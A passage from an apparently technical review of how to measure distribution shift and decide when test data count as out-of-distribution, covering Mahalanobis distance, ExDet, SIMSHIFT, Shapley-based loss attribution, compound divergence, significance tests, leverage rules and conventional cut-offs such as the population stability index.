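Here x is the list of a test slide's values, μ is the list of training means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (1.5, 1.5), D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 2.37, so the distance is about 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so the distance is about 6.7.

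In effect, the formula divides the distance from the centre by the spread of the training data in that direction. The training slides form a long, thin ellipse, with a standard deviation of 1.38 along its length and 0.316 across it. Both test slides are 2.12 from the centre in a straight line, but (1.5, 1.5) lies along the ellipse and (1.5, −1.5) across it. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, about 31% of training slides are farther from the centre than (1.5, 1.5), but only about one in six billion would be farther than (1.5, −1.5).

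*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes shifts in which each input keeps its distribution and only the dependence between inputs changes. Tests of one input at a time miss these shifts, while tests of all the covariances together are so sensitive that they can raise false alarms. Suppose cell size and nucleus size are independent in training but have a correlation of 0.9 in testing. Each input's histogram stays the same, yet the KL divergence from training to test data is 0.83, the same as if one input's mean had moved by 1.3 standard deviations.

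### How small shifts add up

The Mahalanobis distance also applies to two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. We replace x with the mean of the test data and call the result Δ. This corresponds to d in the brightness example, so the total variation is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

If the inputs are independent, Δ² is the sum of the squared shifts. Suppose each slide has 100 independent measurements, and each measurement shifts by 0.3 standard deviations at the second hospital. For a single measurement, the total variation is 0.12, and the best possible classifier would misidentify the hospital 44% of the time. For all 100, Δ² = 100 × 0.09 = 9, so Δ = 3, the total variation is 0.87, and the error rate falls to 7%. A researcher who examined the measurements separately could easily miss the difference between the hospitals. With 50 slides from each hospital, the standard error of each difference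 in means is 0.2, so a shift of 0.3 would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

Correlation between measurements can increase or decrease Δ, even when the individual shifts stay the same size. Suppose every pair of the 100 measurements has a correlation of 0.9. If they all shift upwards by 0.3, Δ is 0.32 and the total variation is 0.13, because the measurements tend to move together anyway. If half shift upwards by 0.3 and half downwards by 0.3, Δ is 9.5 and the total variation is practically 1.

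Small extensions in the range of each input also compound. Suppose the training data are spread evenly over a box, and the test data over a box that contains it and is 10% longer on every side. With p inputs, the training box fills (1/1.1)^p of the test box, so the share of the test box outside it is 9% with one input, 17% with two, 61% with ten and over 99.9% with a hundred. A researcher could accurately describe any of these tests as going 10% beyond the training range.

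A range check accepts every point inside the box, even though some may be far from any training data. Training data that fill a circle cover 79% of the smallest square around it, but data that fill a ten-dimensional ball cover only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it.

### ExDet: separating new values from new combinations

Ecologists face this problem when they predict where a species could live. They fit a model to the climate of places where the species has been recorded, then apply it to another continent or a future climate. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) proposed ExDet, short for extrapolation detection, a tool that distinguishes values outside the range of a single input from new combinations of familiar values.

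ExDet first finds the smallest and largest values of each climate variable in the reference data, which serve as the training data. If a new site lies outside a variable's range, it gets a negative score for that variable, equal to its distance beyond the range as a fraction of the range's width. ExDet then adds up the scores. If a site's rainfall exceeds that of the wettest reference site by 20% of the rainfall range, and its temperature exceeds that of the hottest by 10% of the temperature range, its total score is −0.3. The documentation for *r.exdet*, an implementation for the mapping software GRASS, contrasts this with an older index that keeps only the most negative value, which would be −0.2 here.

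If a site is inside every range, ExDet computes its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the reference data. Common implementations divide this by the largest distance of any reference site. A score between 0 and 1 then means the site's conditions are familiar, and a score above 1 means the combination is new. In the example with cells and nuclei, if the farthest training slide were at a distance of 4, the slide at (1.5, 1.5) would score below 1 and the slide at (1.5, −1.5) above 1. According to the documentation for *compute_extrapolation*, an implementation in the statistical language R, every site outside the range of even one variable gets a negative score. ExDet therefore doesn't show whether such a site also has an unusual combination of values.

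ExDet also identifies the most influential variable for each site. For a site outside the ranges, this is the variable with the most negative score. For a new combination, the tool leaves out each variable in turn, recomputes the Mahalanobis distance, and picks the variable whose removal reduces it by the largest percentage. With only two inputs, the reductions can be equal. Leaving out either cell size or nucleus size reduces the distance of the slide at (1.5, −1.5) from 6.7 to 1.5. Neither measurement is unusual by itself, so it makes little sense to attribute the distance to one of them.

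Mesgaran and colleagues applied the tool to *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points lay within the range of the reference data on every climate variable. A range check would have missed the 6,617 of these points (61%) whose combinations of values did not fit the correlations in the reference data.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single cloud around their mean. Suppose half of the training slides come from tissue sections 2 micrometres thick and half from sections 5 micrometres thick. A section of 3.5 micrometres lies at the mean, so its distance is 0 and it would count as more familiar under ExDet than any slide in the training set. *dsmextra*, a software package for surveys of marine mammals and other wildlife, helps in such cases because it pairs ExDet with a second measure, the percentage of reference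 data nearby. Here that percentage would be zero if "nearby" were defined narrowly.

A single outlier can also distort the result in implementations that divide by the largest distance. If one faulty reference record lies at a distance of 10, everything up to 10 counts as familiar, including the slide with large cells and small nuclei.

### Scaling and weighting the inputs

Any distance that combines inputs has to put them on a common scale. Standardising each input removes the dependence on units, but it still counts redundant inputs separately, so a change in brightness counts twice if the dataset contains two nearly identical brightness readings. The Mahalanobis distance is also independent of units, but it counts such a change about once.

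But the Mahalanobis distance also magnifies small departures from a strong correlation between inputs. If the two brightness readings have a correlation of 0.999, a slide on which they differ by half a standard deviation is at a distance of at least 11. A model that averages the two readings would still give almost the same output.

The scale of the Mahalanobis distance D also depends on the number of inputs, p, because D² averages p over the training points. A distance of 6.7 is typical of training data with 45 inputs, since 6.7² is about 45, but it would be extraordinary with two. Researchers who report a Mahalanobis distance should therefore also report the number of inputs.

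The Mahalanobis distance also requires enough data to estimate the covariance matrix. With 100 inputs, the matrix contains 5,050 variances and covariances. If there are 100 training slides or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so we can't compute the distance without further assumptions. With slightly more slides, the inverse exists but is very unstable.

None of these corrections accounts for how much each input affects the model's output. Suppose the output is x₁ + 0.01x₂, with both inputs standardised and independent. A shift of 3 in x₂ moves the data three times as far as a shift of 1 in x₁, but changes the output by only 0.03 instead of 1. One remedy is to multiply each input by its importance to the model before computing distances, as ecologists do in a method called the area of applicability.

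Importance weights make the distance specific to one model, as learned features do. They can also mislead, because researchers estimate them on the training data. If every training slide has almost the same thickness, thickness will look unimportant, and a large change in it would get a small weight even if it ruined the predictions.

### Shifting one dominant parameter: SIMSHIFT

Another approach is to have experts choose the most important input and shift only that. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIMSHIFT*, a benchmark for neural surrogates, which are networks that learn to predict the results of slow engineering simulations. It covers hot rolling of metal slabs, sheet metal forming, an electric motor's rotor and a heatsink for cooling electronics. For each simulation, they split the range of the dominant parameter into separate training and test regions, with easy,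 medium and hard versions. This parameter is the percentage by which the rollers reduce the slab's thickness in hot rolling, and the number of fins for the heatsink.

To check the experts' choices, Setinek and colleagues trained networks on the full range of parameters and plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions. They report that the clusters in the plots matched the chosen parameters. But three of the four parameters formed distinct clusters in the hot rolling plot, so the choice of thickness reduction still depended on the experts' judgement.

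The researchers warn that differences in input values can be a misleading measure of how hard a shift is for a model. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish between simulated outputs from the training and test regions, and computed the proxy A-distance from its error.

| Split | Electric motor | Sheet metal forming | Heatsink | Hot rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.211 | 0.622 | 0.765 | 1.470 |
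| Medium | 0.314 | 0.929 | 1.767 | 1.765 |
| Hard | 0.421 | 1.123 | 1.995 | 1.787 |

Within each simulation, the distance increases with difficulty, but the difficulty labels are relative to that simulation's other splits and can't be compared across simulations. The hard motor split has a distance of 0.421 from its training data, less than the easy forming split's 0.622. The classifier confused the two regions 39% of the time on the hard motor split and about 0.1% of the time on the hard heatsink split.

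A distance computed from the inputs could not have shown these differences. The training and test regions never overlap, so a classifier given the dominant parameter could separate them perfectly, and the proxy A-distance would be 2 for all twelve splits. A distance computed from the outputs is more informative, but it requires simulations of the test region, so an engineer who uses a surrogate to avoid running them can't compute it for a new design.

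Across simulations, larger distances went with larger losses, as Setinek and colleagues observe. But the loss also depended heavily on the network. On the medium motor split, a network called PointNet had a normalised error of 0.188 in the training region and 0.267 in the test region, while another, Transolver, had 0.059 and 0.057. On the medium hot-rolling split the order was reversed. PointNet's error rose from 0.035 to 0.305, and Transolver's from 0.028 to about 0.94. (These figures are for networks without any special training to adapt to the test region.)

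In the researchers' hot rolling tests, PointNet's error also rose from the easy split to the medium and then the hard one. The proxy A-distance barely changed between medium and hard, from 1.765 to 1.787, which is the saturation expected near its maximum of 2.

Because real shifts rarely affect just one parameter, Setinek and colleagues also ran a hot rolling experiment in which they shifted the slab's surface temperature along with the thickness reduction. They concluded that the two-parameter shift was harder because the gap between training and test error grew for every network, but their figures only partly support this. PointNet's test error was 0.294, slightly lower than the 0.305 with one shifted parameter, and the difference between its test and training errors fell from 0.270 to 0.264. The ratio of its test error to its training error rose from 8.7 to 9.8, but that is because the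 training error fell.

Shifting the surface temperature as well made predictions considerably worse, but nearly all of the damage was to the temperature output, and averaging over all outputs hid it. PointNet's error in predicting temperature rose from 5.1 to 15.7 kelvins, while its error in predicting deformation fell from 9.7 to 8.7 millimetres. A third network, GraphSAGE, showed the same pattern, and its temperature error rose from 3.9 to 14.0 kelvins.

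### Which shift caused the loss?

The SIMSHIFT researchers controlled the shifts themselves, but when a model does badly at a new hospital, no one knows in advance which of the many differences is responsible. The largest change in the data may not be the cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and that some even improve its performance.

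One method divides the loss among the shifts with Shapley values, which come from game theory and share a total among contributors. Suppose a second hospital has a new stain and a different mix of patients, and accuracy falls by 11 percentage points. With only the new stain it would have fallen by 4 points, and with only the new patients by 1. The stain therefore lowers accuracy by 4 points if we introduce it before the patients, and by 10 if we introduce it after them, because the loss grows from 1 to 11. The Shapley value of the stain is the average of the two, 7 points. The same calculation gives the patients 4 points, and the two values add up to 11. Each value is larger than the loss from that shift alone because the two shifts together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

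Usually no hospital differs from the training data only in its stain, so Zhang and colleagues estimate what would happen if one did by reweighting the training data. If a kind of slide would be twice as common after the change, each such slide counts double. They compute the weights with classifiers trained to tell the two datasets apart, much as in the proxy A-distance.

Reweighting can't add slides that are missing from the training data, so the method assumes that the support of each test distribution lies within that of the corresponding training distribution. This rules out, for example, a stain colour that the first hospital never produced. The method can therefore explain losses from changed proportions, but not from values outside the training range, which are often what people mean when they call a test OOD.

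It also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts Y from X. In one case X depends on Y, and the distribution of Y shifts. In the other Y depends on X, and the distribution of X shifts. The model's error increases by the same amount in both cases, but the increase is due to Y in the first and X in the second. In general, observational data alone isn't enough to determine which variable influences the other.

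Without the graph, one might also attribute the loss to too many variables. Suppose a new microscope lamp makes slides brighter, which changes their measured contrast, which in turn changes the estimated size of the nuclei. All three measurements have shifted, but only the relation between lamp and brightness is new. A method that treated the measurements separately would divide the loss among all three.

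Computation is another limit, because the exact calculation requires the model's performance under every combination of shifts, and ten shifts have 1,024 combinations. Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many shifts.

*ShapShift* (2026) describes alternatives that require less knowledge. One needs only a division of the inputs into two groups, not a full causal graph. Another splits the loss into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift, without identifying individual inputs.

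Researchers can also use Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes comparing these contributions between training and new data, and shows that they change even when only the correlation between inputs has changed. Take a model that adds two standardised inputs. If the inputs are independent, the contribution of x₁ is x₁. If they have correlation ρ, it is x₁ + ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2, because each input now helps predict the other. For the slide at (1.5, −1.5), a correlation of 0.9 raises the contribution from 1.5 to 2.85. This method can detect a shift in how the model uses its inputs without correct answers for the new data, but it can't measure how much the shift has reduced accuracy.

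### New combinations of familiar parts

A Mahalanobis distance makes little sense for sentences and computer programs, which consist of discrete parts, but the distinction between new values and new combinations still applies. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If a model has trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" contains only familiar atoms in a new compound.

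Keysers and colleagues built CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. The model has to translate each question into a database query. They generated the questions with a fixed set of grammatical and logical rules, so they could record which rules went into each one. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules applied together are the compounds.

They measure how similar two frequency distributions are with the Chernoff coefficient:

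C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test data. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no items in common. The divergence is 1 − C_α. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. They chose the lower value for compounds because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its frequency matches.

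The researcher's choice of α can determine which of two test sets counts as farther from its training data. Suppose one dataset has two compounds, with shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in testing. In a second dataset, training contains only one of the compounds, while the test set has equal amounts of both. With α = 0.5, the divergence is 0.40 for the first dataset and 0.29 for the second. With α = 0.1, it is 0.15 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

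An algorithm makes each split by adding questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing each to bring the two divergences close to their targets. In the splits with the highest compound divergence, it was about 0.7, while the atom divergence was no more than 0.02. In a random split, both were 0.

Older methods of splitting the data are much closer to random than their names suggest. On CFQ, a common method that keeps the test set's query patterns out of the training set gave a compound divergence of only 0.008, while training on short outputs and testing on long ones gave 0.176. These splits were all meant to test whether models can recombine familiar parts, but they require very different amounts of recombination.

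Keysers and colleagues then trained three kinds of network that were standard at the time. On random splits of CFQ, the networks got between 97% and 99% of the queries right. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, they got between 15% and 19% right, even though they had about 96,000 training examples and had seen all the atoms. Accuracy fell steadily between these extremes as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11% to 22% for the difference in length between training and test examples.

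The relation between compound divergence and accuracy varied by task. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 on SCAN, a simpler dataset of navigation commands, but not on CFQ. On CFQ, the split by output length was harder than expected from its compound divergence, probably because the test outputs were also longer than any in training.

*-CFQ* (2020) reports that the negative relation also holds for networks designed to recombine familiar parts. All these scores come from networks of 2019 and 2020, so they don't show what current language models can do. The measure is still usable because it depends only on the data. But a model already trained on a large part of the internet has seen far more than the CFQ training set, so the compound divergence of the split no longer measures how new the test questions are to that model.

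Most datasets don't record the rules behind each example. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to human-written questions by defining atoms and compounds from the target query alone. In a query about the longest river, "longest" and "river" are atoms and their combination is a compound. The algorithm swaps pairs of examples between the training and test sets as long as this raises the compound divergence and every atom in the test set still appears in the training set. These splits can be much harder than splits that only separate query templates.

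### Splits by factor

For images, researchers can construct similar splits if they know the factors that produced each picture, such as an object's colour, size and position. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used four datasets of this kind and asked models to recover the factors from the picture. They compared four ways of splitting the data:

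| Split | What the training data lack |
|---|---|
| Random | No particular values or combinations |
| Composition | Certain combinations of values, though each value occurs |
| Interpolation | Some values in the middle of a factor's range |
| Extrapolation | All values above a cut-off |

Each of the four splits put about 30% of the pictures in the training set and 70% in the test set, with no picture in both. Because this is true even of the random split, a measure of overlap between the pictures could not distinguish the four. Seeing that the splits pose different problems requires knowledge of the factors.

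Excluding a small share of each factor's values can remove most of the combinations from training. With five factors, excluding the top 21% of each factor's values leaves only about 30% of the combinations. A test picture from the other 70% may have anywhere from one to five excluded values.

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 17 different methods. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of real objects on a robotic finger, all the methods did much worse on the composition, interpolation and extrapolation splits than on the random one. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, models largely succeeded on the same kinds of composition and interpolation split, and only extrapolation caused a large drop. The researchers suggest this is because the floor, walls and object are always in roughly the same place in those pictures, so a model can read each colour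 from a fixed spot.

In other tests, only one factor took values outside the training data. The models made large errors on that factor but still predicted the others almost as well as on a random split, though with more variation. This matches the hot-rolling experiment, where a shift in temperature mainly affected the predicted temperatures. When a factor went beyond the training range, the models usually predicted a value closer to the training average than the true one. For instance, a model trained on small and medium objects would tend to underestimate the size of a large one.

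A model can sometimes predict the outcome of a new combination of familiar values, but its success depends on assumptions about how the inputs interact. Šola and colleagues study an extreme case in which each training example has only one active input. For example, a laboratory might test many drugs separately at various doses, then want to predict the effects of giving several together at those same doses. The single-drug results are enough if the effects add up, but if the drugs interact, those results are usually compatible with many different joint effects.

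Šola and colleagues prove that one class of interactions can still be identified. In their model, random variation enters before the response is computed, as if each patient received a slightly stronger or weaker dose than the nominal one. The spread of responses to a single drug then shows how the response curve behaves at higher combined doses, provided the interaction part of the response always changes in the same direction as the random variation. Their guarantee covers every combination of doses that occur separately in training. In ExDet's terms, it applies to sites that score above 1 but not to those below 0.

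## Can the data alone fix the threshold?

None of the distances described so far includes a threshold above which a test counts as out-of-distribution. Someone has to choose one, and it would be convenient to do so from the inputs alone, before a pathologist has diagnosed any slides from the second hospital. A significance test seems like a natural choice because it already has a cut-off.

### Significance tests

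A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that two sets of data come from the same distribution. The researcher measures the distance between them and compares it with the distances that chance alone would produce. In a permutation test, the researcher pools the slides from both hospitals, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this many times. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at a significance level α of 5%.

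Caron and colleagues describe a version based on the Wasserstein distance that takes its cut-off from the training data. They set aside 20% of the training data, measure its distance from the other 80%, and repeat this with different random splits. The cut-off, or critical value, is the 1 − α quantile of these distances, so a test set counts as OOD if it is farther from the training data than nearly all the held-out parts are. This method has the advantage of comparing the test set with ordinary in-distribution samples. But the test set has to be about as large as the held-out parts, because small samples look more distant by chance.

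In the theoretical analysis, the test statistic is √m × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance and m is the number of test items. For any fixed distance above zero, however small, the statistic will therefore exceed the critical value once m is large enough. If W shrinks fast enough as m grows that √m × W approaches zero, no test detects the shift more often than it raises false alarms.

Suppose the average brightness of slides at the second hospital is 0.05 standard deviations higher than at the first. With n slides from each hospital, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), so z = 0.05 × √(n/2). This gives 0.35 for 100 slides per hospital and 11.2 for 100,000, and z reaches the usual limit of 1.96 at about 3,100. Under that limit, the second hospital's slides would count as in-distribution in a small study and OOD in a large one, although the best possible guess based on brightness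 would identify a slide's hospital only 51% of the time.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example from banking. A bank built a model on 100,000 clients, half of them men. In a later sample of 100,000, 50.5% are men. The p-value is 0.15%, so a test would reject the hypothesis that the population is stable, though few bankers would worry about such a change. With 1,000 clients in the later sample, the same percentages would give a p-value of roughly 75%. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the vanishing p-value problem.

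A test can also detect a difference that has nothing to do with the model. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) planted artificial shifts in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. A test that compared each column separately raised an alarm everywhere, with or without a planted shift, because some columns resembled identification numbers and the sampling method made their values differ. A test based on MMD, with a threshold calibrated on data without shifts, detected 80.4% of the strong shifts and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time. Researchers can use this calibration to control false alarms, but not to determine which shifts matter.

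One remedy for the sample-size problem is to test whether the distance exceeds some tolerance Δ rather than zero. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) develops such a test for the distribution of an outcome given the inputs. With more data, the test more reliably determines whether the distance exceeds Δ. But Δ is the threshold we were looking for, and the researcher has to supply it, as in OODBench.

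*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) instead uses sample size as a unit of distance. Suppose an experiment finds that a treatment helps, and we want to know whether this would hold in another population. The method calculates how many observations a test would need to detect the smallest change in the mix of participants that would reverse the finding. A shift that takes more observations than that to detect is too small to overturn the finding. This threshold has a clear justification, but it depends on the experiment's outcomes as well as its inputs.

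### Quantiles, sigmas and leverage

Another approach is to judge each test point by the spread of the training data. Under a quantile rule, a point is outside if it is farther from the centre than, say, 95% of the training points. This puts 5% of the training data outside, along with about 5% of any ordinary held-out set. The rule fixes the share of false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar points it catches. Caron and colleagues used a Wasserstein detector to find pictures of clothing among handwritten digits. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the digits and caught 75.8% of the clothes.

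Other rules set the threshold at the largest distance in the training data, as common implementations of ExDet do with their threshold of 1. A new point from the same distribution exceeds the largest of n training distances with probability 1/(n + 1). The threshold therefore becomes more lenient as the training set grows, even if the distribution stays the same.

For linear regression, statisticians often use leverage:

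h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is the table of training inputs, with n rows and p columns, one of which is usually a constant. The average leverage of the training points is p/n. With a constant column and a large training set, the leverage is about (1 + D²)/n, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so both measures rank points in the same order. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) lists two common limits, the highest leverage in the training data and two or three times the average. Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure often use three times the average.

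Leverage has a better theoretical basis than most distances because it is proportional to the variance of the model's prediction at x. If the linear model is correct, predictions at high-leverage points are less certain. But this holds only if the same linear relation continues beyond the training data, which is in doubt when a researcher extrapolates.

For other kinds of model, Ash and colleagues use Hotelling's T², which is D² computed with the estimated mean and covariance matrix. Their limit is three standard deviations above the average T² of the training data. These rules are not equally strict, though they all use three, as the table shows for a large, normally distributed training set.

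| A point is outside if | Share of training data outside, 2 inputs | Share of training data outside, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| its distance is above the median | 50% | 50% |
| its distance is above the 95th percentile | 5% | 5% |
| its leverage is over twice the average | 8% | 2% |
| its leverage is over three times the average | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| its T² is over three standard deviations above the average | 1.8% | 0.9% |
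| its distance is above the maximum | 0% | 0% |

In the example with cells and nuclei, the slide at (1.5, −1.5), which has large cells and small nuclei, is outside under every rule here unless the training data contain an extreme outlier. The slide at (1.5, 1.5) is outside only under the median rule.

The rules also give the same result for an extreme case that Ash and colleagues describe. They fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients and searched for the inputs with the highest predicted disease progression. The search found a combination with a leverage of 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. It paired high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because LDL is part of the total.

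The rules disagree closer to the training data. With 11 coefficients and 289 training patients, the average leverage is about 0.038, and three times that is 0.11. The training patient with a leverage of 0.18 is an extrapolation under the rule based on the average but not under the rule based on the maximum. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), which documents the software that Ash and colleagues worked on, lists default multipliers of 1 for the maximum and 3 for the average, and users can change both.

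Ash and colleagues also tested their T² limit on simulated data. It rarely flagged ordinary points, but it often missed mild extrapolation. They counted a point as extrapolation if less than 5% of the true distribution lay farther out. The simulation thus compared one cut-off with another, and because the T² limit was farther out, it had to miss some of the mild cases. The method was also less likely to flag a point when training data were scarce. The researchers defend this because correlations in a small sample may be due to chance. But a model trained on less data can then appear to have a larger region of familiar inputs.

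### A pipeline and a flame

Two recent engineering papers show how much can depend on the choice of limit. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *MGSB*, trained a network to detect leaks in a pipe carrying water and air, which can flow as small bubbles, elongated plugs or large slugs of gas. They held out one group of flow conditions at a time and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the held-out pressure readings from the training data, using 32 features of the network. They described readings beyond the median training distance as "formally outside the training region".

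Setting the threshold at the median puts about half of the training readings outside the training region too. About half of a random held-out set from the same conditions would also fall outside, so crossing the median can't show that a reading is "genuinely OOD", although the paper claims it does.

The average distances were 5.32 for held-out bubble flow, 4.96 for plug flow and 4.74 for slug flow. The paper doesn't report the median, so readers can't tell how far beyond it these are. With an ordinary covariance matrix, D² would average 32 over the training data, which corresponds to a distance of about 5.7, more than any of the three. Suleiman and colleagues adjusted the matrix in a way that reduces typical training distances, so their held-out readings may still have been unusual, but the averages don't establish that. Bubble flow was also, oddly, the farthest away, even though it was the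 most common regime, at 47.5% of the samples.

The paper's main "OOD" score doesn't use this distance, but measures how well the network detects leaks after the researchers delete 30% of the input features at random and add noise. The network scored 0.783, where 1 is perfect, while a standard network with the same special training scored 0.068. This is good evidence that the network is robust to faulty sensors, regardless of which readings lie beyond the median.

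Pash, Hassanaly and Yellapantula (2024), in *a priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models*, studied a network that predicts the fine-scale mixing in turbulent flames that coarse simulations can't resolve. To make the network recognise unfamiliar inputs, they generated artificial inputs outside the training data and trained it to respond to them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. A new input counts as out-of-distribution if the network's response to it is close enough to that one.

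"Close enough" meant within 0.6σ. The researchers chose the multiplier 0.6 through a sensitivity analysis, varying it and checking which parts of two flames the network flagged. The results changed much less below 0.6 than above it, which suggests that somewhat lower values would have led to similar conclusions. But stability isn't enough to identify the right threshold, because at a multiplier of zero, practically nothing would count as OOD and the results would be very stable.

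As a separate check, Pash and colleagues computed each point's distance to its nearest neighbour in the training and test data, and found that the network flagged points where this distance was largest. They also suggest a more systematic method: define OOD points by their nearest-neighbour distance, then choose the multiplier that keeps false alarms below a set rate. That would give the multiplier a clear purpose, but someone would still have to pick the cut-off for the nearest-neighbour distance.

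Their results also show why the origin of the data is a poor guide to whether a point is OOD. No points counted as OOD in one flame that was absent from the training data, but some did in another flame that had contributed to it. The researchers think their method of thinning out the training data had removed too many rare points. They conclude that good predictions on a new flame may show that the training data were broad enough, not that the model can extrapolate.

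### Conventional cut-offs

Some fields have settled on fixed numbers. Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit-scoring model. They divide borrowers into categories, such as bands of credit scores, and calculate

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) log(p_j/q_j)

where q_j and p_j are the shares of category j when the bank built the model and now. This is the KL divergence in one direction plus the KL divergence in the other. The usual reading is that a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. In the brightness example, the sum of the two divergences is d², so these limits correspond to shifts of about 0.32 and 0.5 standard deviations.

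*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both limits to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. It calls the limits arbitrary because they are not tied to a defined size of shift or to sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use the limits without reference to error rates. The limits also vary between sources. Minitab's software guide, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, calls distributions severely different at 0.2.

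Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often a PSI of 0.25 or more would occur by chance. With 50 borrowers in ten equal categories and no real change, it happened 24% of the time. The reason is that the PSI averages roughly (number of categories − 1)/(number of borrowers) when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 here. With 500 borrowers it never did. (Minitab's guide asserts the opposite trend, that the PSI tends to increase with sample size.)

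In a second simulation, the true divergence was 0.1. With 500 borrowers in ten categories, the PSI reached 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. Potgieter and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but 0.1 is well below 0.25, so it should not trigger a limit of 0.25. The first simulation reveals a real statistical flaw, but whether the second does depends on what size of shift should worry a bank.

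As an alternative, they let the bank choose a tolerance δ for the change in any category's share, and they adjust the test to the sample size. They also show that if the probability of default within each category stays the same, the average for all borrowers can change by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default probabilities. Suppose five categories have default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%. With δ = 0.05, the average can change by at most 1.5 percentage points. A bank can judge whether a change of that size is acceptable, which is much harder to do with a PSI of 0.25.

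du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure based on effect sizes, which don't depend on sample size. For the bank with 50.5% men, it is only 0.01. But their recommended limit of 0.1 is another rule of thumb, which they chose after looking at numerical examples.

Protein researchers often split their data so that no test protein shares more than about 30% of its sequence with any training protein. Evidence for this cut-off comes from a 1999 study in which Burkhard Rost compared more than a million pairs of proteins with known structures. Around 90% of the pairs above roughly 30% sequence identity were related, compared with fewer than 10% of those below 25%. The cut-off is therefore a well-founded way to infer from sequences that two proteins share an ancestor and a similar structure. But Rost did not study when a neural network's predictions start to fail, and related proteins can share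 less than 30% of their sequence.

In education and other social sciences, researchers want to know whether the result of an experiment applies to a wider population. Elizabeth Tipton proposed a generalizability index for this in 2014. The researcher first fits a model that predicts from a school's characteristics, for example, whether it took part in the experiment. The index then measures the overlap between participants' and the population's scores on this model:

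B = ∫ √(f(s)g(s)) ds

where f and g are the two densities. It is the Chernoff coefficient with α = 0.5, the one that Keysers and colleagues used for atoms. By Tipton's rules of thumb, a sample with an index above 0.9 is about as similar to the population as a random sample would be, while one below 0.5 is too different to support generalisation. For two normal distributions with equal spread, these limits correspond to shifts of about 0.9 and 2.4 standard deviations.

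The upper limit at least has a meaningful reference point, a random sample. But the index covers only the characteristics in the model and weights them by how well they predict participation, so a characteristic that strongly affects whether the treatment works may have little influence on it.

The conventions also differ widely. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations in a normally distributed score would exceed the level at which a bank considers rebuilding its model, but for the same shift Tipton's index would be 0.96, well above her upper limit.

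### From reproducibility to transportability

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a diagnostic model on new patients. The usual advice is to use patients who are "different but related", but Debray, Koffijberg and colleagues pointed out in a conference abstract, *A framework for evaluating and distinguishing validity and generalization of prediction models*, that there were no criteria for what counts as different but related. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) then proposed a scale in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. It runs from reproducibility, where the model works on new patients from the same population, to transportability, where it works in different but related populations.

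Debray and colleagues place a test on this scale by fitting what they call a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the original or the new sample. It resembles the classifier behind the proxy A-distance, but it uses the patients' diagnoses as well as the inputs of the model being tested. They use the c-statistic, or AUC, to measure how well it separates the two samples. A value of 0.5 means that the samples are indistinguishable, and higher values put the test closer to transportability.

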